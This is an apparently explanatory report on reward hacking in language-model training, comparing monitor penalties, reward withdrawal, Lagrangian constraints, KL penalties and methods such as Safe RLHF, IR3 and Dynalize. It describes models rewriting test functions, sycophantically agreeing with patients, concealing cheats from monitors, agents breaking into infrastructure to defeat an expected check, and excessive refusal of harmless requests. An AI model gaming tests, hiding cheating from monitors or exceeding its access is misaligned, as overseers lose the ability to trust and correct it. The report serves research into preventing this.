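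The deterrence condition alone doesn't predict this, because on any task that the model sometimes fails, cheating without a penalty earns more reward on average. One possible explanation is that GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rest of its group. Training therefore hardly favours a cheat when most of the group passes honestly, but favours it strongly when all the others fail. Wong and colleagues extended the runs on easy problems from 400 to 800 steps and saw only minor changes, so the easier problems probably did more than delay the hacking.

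Their medical chat experiment tested a subtler hack. The model answered patients' questions, each followed by a leading question that suggested a diagnosis. Half of the suggested diagnoses were wrong. An answer that matched a physician's earned 1 point. An incorrect answer that agreed with the patient earned 0.5, to imitate a judge that favours pleasing answers.

A model that always agreed with the suggested answer would average 0.75 points. On the standard questions, the model's own answers matched the physician's only 25% of the time. A 1-point penalty would have to catch every agreement with a wrong suggestion to lower the average for always agreeing to 0.25, the same as for answering independently. On an easier set, where the model's own answers matched 56% of the time, the penalty would need to catch only about 38% of agreements with wrong suggestions to make the two averages equal.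 These figures assume that the penalty is never applied by mistake and that the model can't tell which suggestions are wrong.

A probe with a standard penalty didn't reduce hacking here. Wong and colleagues then used easier questions, lowered the probe's threshold and dropped flagged answers instead of penalising them. Hacking fell by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and performance fell by 1.2 points. The probe caught 75% of hacks instead of 18%, but it also flagged 48% of honest answers. Penalising that many honest answers would have badly hurt honest work, whereas dropping them only loses some training data. A stronger judge, with a lower threshold and easier questions, reduced hacking by 23.2 points without hurting performance. The same approach worked less consistently in the biography experiment, where the improved probe reduced hacking by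 only 9 points.

### Why penalties can favour hidden cheating

So far, q has been the same for every cheat. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, models a system that can also conceal its cheating at some cost. For illustration, suppose the monitor catches 90% of open cheats and 20% of concealed ones, and that concealment costs the model 0.1 points. Without false alarms, the average rewards are:

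| Option | No penalty | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open cheating | 1 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −3.5 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Honest work, easy task | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Honest work, hard task | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A penalty of 1 or 2 leads to honest work on the easy task and concealed cheating on the hard one. Hochberg finds more generally that a penalty restores honest effort where the system is confident of success. Elsewhere, it replaces open cheating with concealed cheating if concealment reduces the reward by less than the penalty would and still earns more reward than honest work. The monitor would detect much less cheating on both tasks.

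A penalty of 5 makes honest work the best option on both tasks, but only if the monitor rarely flags honest work by mistake. With a false alarm rate of 5%, honest work on the hard task would earn −0.15, less than either concealed cheating or an empty answer. Hochberg finds that on unsolvable tasks where cheating and concealing it take little effort, a penalty deters cheating only if detection is nearly certain.

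Gans and Holden reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, rare audits with large sanctions deter every type of agent if evidence survives attempts to hide it and agents can't learn in advance which work will be audited. If an agent can erase the evidence, q is zero for a concealed cheat, so the size of the penalty no longer matters. Developers then have to make violations less rewarding or concealment harder. Gans and Holden's model also implies that stronger auditing makes the remaining violations better hidden.

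They apply this to an incident in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into parts of the AI company Hugging Face's infrastructure. Many had already obtained the answers they needed by unauthorised means, but they kept attacking other systems to look for ways to defeat a check on how they had found the answers. The benchmark's published description had led them to expect this check, but OpenAI's grader did not include one.

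Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, uses the same arithmetic to argue that when breaking a rule increases reward despite the penalties, training can teach a model to treat the rule as an obstacle rather than as evidence of what its developers want. More training can then make the model less safe, because it gets better at avoiding detection. Baum accepts that better monitors help but argues that they don't solve the underlying problem.

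This argument concerns incentives, and training doesn't always find the policy with the highest reward. Jiang and colleagues' monitor still worked after 360 steps of training against it. But they trained only one 8-billion-parameter model, and they leave open how well the monitor would withstand deliberate attempts to defeat it.

### Alternatives to a penalty

A developer can withdraw the reward for a flagged attempt instead of subtracting points. In the first example, a cheat then earns 1 − q on average, so honest work earns more if q is above 1 − p. The monitor has to catch more than 20% of cheats on the easy task and more than 90% on the hard one. A 1-point penalty would give a cheat the same average, but when the reward is withdrawn instead, an honest failure has nothing to lose. Honest work therefore never earns less than an empty answer, which removes the main cause of collapse. Hochberg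 finds that withdrawing the reward can favour concealment, though it doesn't always. In the concealment example, a hidden cheat would still earn 0.7 on the hard task.

Dropping flagged samples is gentler still, since the model learns nothing from them. Doing so put no measurable pressure on Wong and colleagues' model to evade the probe. But the model never learns that the flagged behaviour was wrong, and cheats that the monitor misses still earn full reward. Even when Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to drop every successful hack, the model still hacked in four of ten coding runs. The labels did not cover attempts in which the model replaced the test function but failed anyway, or replaced it and also wrote a correct solution. Training reinforced some of these attempts, and the behaviour became more common.

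Jiang and colleagues found a related problem in monitors trained to recognise only successful hacks. When the model could edit the tests, one such monitor scored a shortcut above an honest answer to the same problem only about 15% of the time. Training the monitor on all attempts raised this rate to 99%.

Rewarding honest reports of failure increases the reward for honesty on hard tasks. If the model earns b points for correctly reporting that it can't solve a problem, b only has to exceed what cheating earns. In the concealment example with a penalty of 2, b must be more than 0.5. However, the model would then also score higher by giving up on a task it could solve 40% of the time, so someone has to check the reports. *reporting tasks as reward hackable better than inoculation* proposes a version in which models report that a task can be gamed. Judges would compare each report with what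 the model did, and a few tasks believed to be secure would expose models that report too often. Gans and Holden suggest giving credit for stopping, which works in a similar way.

*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAFT, a method that lets the model learn from detected hacks but confines the resulting updates to a separate set of parameters, which the developer removes after training. Flagged attempts incur no penalty, so the model can't raise its reward by avoiding the monitor. Hu and colleagues found that removing these parameters can prevent hacks, including some that the monitor can't detect, while the model still learns its task. They tested only small models and simple monitors.

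### Whether a constraint on the monitor's score would help

None of these methods enforces a limit on how often the final model may cheat. The penalties in both sets of experiments are fixed, so adding them to the task reward gives a weighted sum. Withdrawing the reward and rewarding honest reports also change the reward, while dropping samples changes the training data. GRAFT comes closest to a hard limit because it removes part of what the model has learned.

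A developer could instead train the model under the constraint that the monitor flags at most a share d of its attempts, with a Lagrange multiplier as the penalty. Training would adjust the multiplier, so the developer would not have to guess between 0.5 and 10. With a monitor as reliable as Jiang and colleagues', the multiplier would keep rising as long as cheats kept the flagged share above d.

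However, the budget limits flags, not cheating. If a share c of attempts are cheats, the monitor flags cq + (1 − c)f of all attempts. The budget therefore allows cheating up to

c = (d − f) / (q − f)

Suppose the budget allows the monitor to flag 5% of attempts, and the monitor flags 3% of honest work. If it catches 90% of cheats, at most 2.3% of attempts can be cheats. If the model learns to escape it and the detection rate falls to 10%, that limit rises to 29%. At a detection rate of 5%, the model can cheat every time. The multiplier would fall as detection got worse, because the share of attempts flagged would be within budget.

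If the budget is below the false alarm rate, honest work can't meet it, so the multiplier keeps rising, as it did when Roy and colleagues set their agents an impossible requirement. The model might then meet the budget by submitting empty answers.

A second monitor that is not used in training can reveal the first problem. Hochberg proposes comparing the two monitors, assuming both are properly calibrated. If the training monitor's flags fall much faster than the second monitor's, the model has probably learned to hide its cheating. Jiang and colleagues found this gap when a monitor they had not used in training flagged the shortcuts that the text classifier had missed. The comparison is less useful if both monitors share the same weaknesses, as Wong and colleagues' judges seemed to.

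A constraint on actions doesn't depend on a monitor. With neutral prompts, Qwen3-8B took shortcuts in 19.5% of attempts when it could edit the tests and in 0.9% when it couldn't, although Jiang and colleagues used different problems for the two measurements. Blocking edits made the main shortcut impossible, however much reward it would have earned. The model could still print the expected answers, and when the prompt allowed this and there was no penalty, reinforcement learning made printing them its usual way to pass.

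## Do constraints stop a language model from over-optimising learned rewards?

Constraints can stop a language model from over-optimising a learned reward if the developer knows roughly the point at which a higher reward stops meaning better output, or can separately measure what goes wrong beyond it. This information has to come from outside the reward, for example from fresh human ratings or labelled examples of hacking. If the constraint also relies on a learned model, training can over-optimise that model too.

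### How a learned reward goes wrong

The coding models in the previous section earned points by passing tests. No program can test whether a story is good or advice is kind, so for such tasks developers train a reward model on human judgements. People read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model learns to give each answer a score, r, such that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

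If answer A scores 1 point more than answer B, the reward model predicts that 73% of people would prefer A. If A scores 2 points more, the prediction is 88%. The developer then trains a language model to write answers that score highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The reward model's scores are most reliable for answers like the ones people compared. As training continues, the language model's answers become less like these and gain features that the reward model overrates, such as wordiness or invented detail that sounds expert. Past some point, the answers get worse as their scores rise. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and it is reward hacking with a learned proxy.

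*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how true quality changes as a model moves away from its starting point. The usual measure of this distance is the KL divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over the trained model's answers, where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained and original models give to an answer. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true score roughly follows

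d × (α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the true score peaks at about 1.36 when d is 2.7, and is back at zero when d is 7.4. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not reduce over-optimisation in those methods and may have made it worse.

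### Penalising departure from the original model

The standard defence is to subtract a multiple of log(π/π₀) from the reward, so that the model loses reward for answers the original model would rarely have written. This KL penalty limits how far the model moves from the original, but it applies whether the model is learning the task or learning to cheat.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the true score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, not on the size of the penalty for moving. The penalty kept the model from moving as far, much as ending training early would.

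Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, found a similar problem when they trained Qwen3-4B on programming tasks. The reward came from tests, not from a learned reward model, and Qwen3-4B could replace the function that ran the tests, as in Wong and colleagues' coding experiment. The figures below are averages over four system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a user's request.

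| Training | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions that rigged the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| No KL penalty | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| KL penalty on all training answers | 40.3% | 0% |
| KL penalty only under the default prompt | 44.2% | Under 0.1% |

The ordinary penalty eliminated the hacking but also most of the improvement in accuracy. In the last row, the model trained with a prompt describing it as a programmer, while the penalty applied only to its answers without a system prompt. It hardly ever hacked as a programmer either, although the penalty did not directly restrict its behaviour there. Zhao and colleagues suggest that discouraging exploits in the default setting makes the model less likely to try them elsewhere, so training has fewer chances to reinforce them.

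Accuracy varied between runs, with standard deviations of up to 6.3 points, so the differences of about 4 points are uncertain. The difference in hacking is far too large to be noise, but it was measured in only one small model with one loophole.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues try to keep the model where the reward is accurate, instead of near its starting point. They link a reward model's accuracy to how flat the reward is around the trained model, meaning how little the reward changes when the trained model's parameters change slightly. Their method steers training towards flatter regions. Models trained this way won more comparisons judged by GPT than models trained with a KL penalty.

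### Capping each reward at its turning point

A developer can also limit the learned rewards themselves. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues were the first to study over-optimisation when a reward has several components, in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023). They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to read a snippet of everyday conversation from the DailyDialog dataset and write the next line.

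The reward had two components, METEOR and an intent score. METEOR compares the wording of the model's line with what the person in the transcript said. The intent score is 1 if a classifier assigns both lines to the same category, such as a question or a piece of information, and 0 otherwise. Instead of human ratings, Moskovitz and colleagues used an evaluation score that combined three other measures of wording with three measures of variety.

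They first trained models on one component at a time, without a KL penalty, and in both cases the evaluation score rose and then fell. To find the joint turning point, they fitted a surface to the evaluation score as a function of the two components and took its highest point, which was at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48. These values differ from the turning points found for each component separately because the two components are correlated.

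They then compared five training methods, all based on the standard algorithm PPO.

| Method | What training aims for | Requirement for each component |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | The highest weighted sum | None |
| PPO-SAT | The smallest weighted squared distance from the turning points | None |
| μ-PPO | Staying close to the original model | At or above its turning point |
| ξ-PPO | Staying close to the original model | Equal to its turning point |
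| All-PPO | The highest weighted sum | At or below its turning point |

The last three methods used Lagrange multipliers to enforce the requirements. The weighted-sum baseline was also partly constrained, because its KL penalty was adjusted during training to keep the model near a target distance from the original. Moskovitz and colleagues chose the baseline's weights, 0.5 for METEOR and 1 for intent, from ten trial runs. Finding the turning points had also taken ten runs, so both approaches used the same number of runs for tuning.

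Over five runs with different random seeds, μ-PPO and ξ-PPO had the highest evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. μ-PPO sets only a minimum, and its intent score kept rising past the turning point. In ξ-PPO the multipliers can become negative, so training pushes a component back down when it goes too high.

All-PPO kept both components below their caps but did worse than the other two constrained methods. Its objective pushes each component up while its constraint pushes it down. In an example run, the multipliers and rewards swung widely, as the simulated walker's behaviour did. Such swings are worse when a limit lies in the middle of a reward's range.

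Moskovitz and colleagues also trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, with three seeds each and the settings they had chosen for the original length. ξ-PPO was more stable. Training on a weighted sum keeps pushing both components up for as long as it lasts, so weights that work well for 128,000 steps may lead to over-optimisation by 384,000.

The caps had to be fairly accurate. When Moskovitz and colleagues lowered both by 10%, the evaluation score rose faster at first but levelled off lower. When they raised both by 10%, the model did not stay close to the original and pushed the components beyond the point where they were useful. Estimating the turning points separately for each component also gave worse results than estimating them jointly.

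### What a cap on the reward can and cannot do

Unlike the constraints in earlier sections, which limit a cost, these limit how much of the proxy reward the agent may collect. This removes the incentive to push a flawed reward to extremes, but it doesn't make the reward more accurate. If the warehouse robot scans 60 parcels per shift when it works as intended, a designer could require exactly 60 scans. The robot would gain nothing from scanning 100, but it could still meet the requirement by doing all 60 scans at the loading door. ξ-PPO also trains the model to stay close to the original model, which helps prevent this kind of behaviour if the original mostly behaved as intended.

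The developer also needs the true measure to find the caps. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that true quality can start to fall while the learned reward is still rising, so the learned reward alone can't reveal the turning point. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest pausing training occasionally for human evaluation.

A developer who can do that could instead stop training when the ratings fall. Moskovitz and colleagues argue that early stopping suits a combined reward poorly because its components stop being useful at different times. That is plausible, but their main comparison has no early-stopped baseline, so it doesn't show how much the constraints add beyond early stopping.

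The researchers also found a way to set the caps in a single run of 256,000 steps, using far less computation than the repeated runs. During the run, a search algorithm proposed a pair of caps, trained the model to reach them, checked the evaluation score and proposed a better pair. This method performed well, but the researchers caution that the range of achievable caps was small, so the search may have had a good chance of starting near a reasonable pair.

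The experiment is strongest as a demonstration of the mechanism. Moskovitz and colleagues deliberately chose an evaluation score that would reveal over-optimisation of both reward components, rather than one that closely matched human preferences. They tested one small model on one dataset, with two components.

### Separate models for helpfulness and harm

Constraints in RLHF can also limit harmful answers while the model learns to be helpful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked workers to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. Workers agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% of the time on safety, compared with 61.65% when other workers gave a single overall preference.

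The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harm rankings and safety labels train a cost model, whose score C is above zero for answers it classifies as unsafe. The model's estimated probability that an answer is unsafe is 1/(1 + e^−C), so a cost of 2 gives a probability of 88% and a cost of −2 gives 12%.

Dai and colleagues first wrote the safety requirement as a cost C ≤ 0 for every answer. They considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead and enforced that limit with a Lagrange multiplier.

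Researchers trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, in three rounds. From the second round, they looked for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training data. The share of answers that workers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and helpfulness rose by 364 Elo points in human comparisons. These gains can't all be attributed to the constraint, because each round also used new prompts, new labels and newly trained reward and cost models.

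For a more direct comparison with fixed penalties, Dai and colleagues trained on R − νC with seven values of ν and used GPT-4 to judge the answers against those of the original model.

| Fixed weight ν | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.5 | Over-optimised helpfulness at the expense of safety |
| 1 or 2 | Improved both, but less than Safe RLHF |
| 5, 10 or 100 | Over-optimised safety at the expense of helpfulness |

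The theory suggests that some fixed weight should do as well as the constraint. Adding a KL penalty also removes the ties that prevented a fixed weight from selecting a 30% risk earlier in the report. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) notes that, for any fixed weights, the best policy then has an exact formula. It makes each answer's probability proportional to

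π₀ × e^(S/β)

where S is the answer's weighted score and β is the size of the KL penalty. Probabilities therefore shift smoothly as a weight changes, with no sudden jump from always to never. If training found the best policy every time, the right fixed weight would reproduce the constrained result exactly. The advantage that Dai and colleagues found may mean that the right weight lay between the seven they tried, or that a changing weight makes learning easier, as Spoor and colleagues suggested for robots.

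### When safe answers offset unsafe ones

A limit on average cost has an extra weakness when costs can be negative. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two prompts. The answer to the first has a cost of −10 and the answer to the second has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. The paper calls this safety compensation.

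The number of collisions or violations in the earlier sections could never fall below zero, so a careful episode left more room for a bad one but couldn't cancel it. Here, a model can offset a harmful answer by being even safer on a prompt where it was already safe, perhaps by refusing more firmly.

Rectified policy optimisation replaces each cost C with max(0, C). The two answers then have costs of 0 and 5, and their average of 2.5 exceeds the limit. Since no rectified cost is negative, the average can be zero only if every answer is safe according to the cost model. Safe answers affect only the helpfulness part of the update, while unsafe ones also incur a penalty. The weight on that penalty rises with each violation, up to a maximum, and never falls.

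Peng and colleagues compared this method with Safe RLHF on two models.

| Model and training | Average cost | Safe, according to the cost model | Safe, according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, rectified | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
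| Llama3.2-3B, rectified | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

With Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average cost was well within the limit, yet the cost model rated almost a quarter of its answers unsafe. Alpaca's average cost was similar under Safe RLHF and the rectified method, but the rectified version gave fewer than half as many unsafe answers. Its helpfulness score also rose by 1.01 points, while the Safe RLHF version's fell by 0.71. A developer using Safe RLHF could set a stricter average limit, but that would push the model to lower the cost of safe answers as well as unsafe ones.

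Even the rectified method guarantees nothing about answers that the cost model misjudges. Peng and colleagues used the same cost model to train the language models and to measure the shares in the third column, so those shares may be too optimistic. GPT-4 judged 28% to 31% of the rectified models' answers unsafe, but mostly on different prompts, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. Peng and colleagues also had to scale the reward and cost updates carefully to prevent the language model from writing meaningless text that both learned models might score well.

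Other researchers have replaced the limit on average cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one successor to Safe RLHF that is designed to guarantee safety with high confidence and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs.

### A penalty and a constraint on the same hacking signal

Few experiments apply both a fixed penalty and a constraint to the same measure of reward hacking. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies both, using a method for repairing models that have already learned to hack a reward.

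Beigi and colleagues first compare a model's answers before and after RLHF to reconstruct the reward it appears to have learned. A second network then splits this reward into a sum of separate features, such as restating a point or adding unnecessary caveats. They take a small set of answers known to be hacked and flag any feature that contributes unusually heavily to those answers' scores. The flagged features sum to a hacking term, H, and the rest of the reward is a cleaned reward, G.

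They used these two parts for further training in several ways:

- **Cleaned reward:** maximise G and ignore H.
- **Penalty:** maximise G − ηH, with a fixed weight η.
- **Constraint:** maximise G while keeping the average of H below a limit, typically 10% to 20% of its original level.

A fourth method, which needs no reinforcement learning, has the model write several answers to each prompt and then trains it to imitate the one with the best penalised score.

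The table compares these methods with ordinary defences in three tests. The first uses an artificial proxy with a known true reward, the second uses a reward that favours long answers, and the third uses a reward that encourages excessive caution.

| Training | True reward | Proxy minus true reward | Rate of longer but worse answers | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original proxy | 3.52 | 1.86 | 0.42 | 23.4% |
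| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 0.35 | 18.2% |
| Length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 0.32 | 16.8% |
| Cleaned reward | 4.21 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 10.8% |
| Penalty on H | 4.38 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 8.2% |
| Constraint on H | 4.35 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 8.8% |
| Imitation | 4.12 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 11.5% |

The fixed penalty and the constraint performed almost identically. Removing H from the reward improved true reward about four-fifths as much as penalising H did. The repaired model had to stay close to the hacked one, so removing H probably left some bad behaviour that penalising H eliminated.

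Identifying the hacking features therefore mattered much more than choosing between a penalty and a constraint. With the constraint, though, the developer doesn't have to tune η by hand.

The limit applies to the hacking score H, which misses some hacking. In a test, a randomly chosen hacked answer had a higher H than a randomly chosen honest one 86% to 91% of the time. Beigi and colleagues also needed about 100 to 500 labelled hacks, so the method depends on someone having already noticed the problem.

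### Writing new penalties during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, look for hacks during training. Their method, Dynalize, keeps the reward model and adds a list of faults, subtracting 0.5 points for each one found in an answer. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and may add to the list one fault that the reward model seems to encourage. A smaller model checks every answer against the list. Dynalize removes faults that no longer appear in the sampled answers.

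Lagrangian training adjusts the weights on a fixed list of costs, whereas Dynalize changes the list of faults and keeps the weight on each fault fixed.

Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient and to write short stories, with 200 training steps for each task. They measured quality with separate benchmarks, which score counselling from 1 to 6 and stories from 0 to 100.

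| Task and training | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Late reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Without the penalties, the reward-model score kept rising while quality fell, which shows that over-optimisation still affects models much larger than GPT-2. The final models trained with Dynalize were better than the best version from ordinary training, so stopping ordinary training early would not have matched them. The model that proposed the penalties also judged the benchmarks, but two other judges confirmed the counselling result. Baldo and colleagues report only one run of each method and didn't compare Dynalize with a constraint.

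The hacks were often repetitive. By the end of ordinary training, about 60% of the counsellor's replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Repetition also spread to the model's reasoning, although the reward model never scored it. The share of reasoning that mentioned the online forum the story prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

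Baldo and colleagues point out that starting one reply with "Okay" is harmless, but starting most replies that way is a problem. A budget would suit this habit better than a penalty on every occurrence. A developer could allow "Okay" at the start of, say, 5% of replies and use a multiplier to find the weight. The developer would still need something like Dynalize to discover the habit first.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model itself. They added about 15,000 new comparisons to the original 30,000 or so. In each new comparison, the better answer had none of the faults that Dynalize had detected in counselling. When they trained with the corrected reward model, benchmark scores again rose and then fell as the reward kept climbing. Most of the faults that Dynalize detected this time were new.
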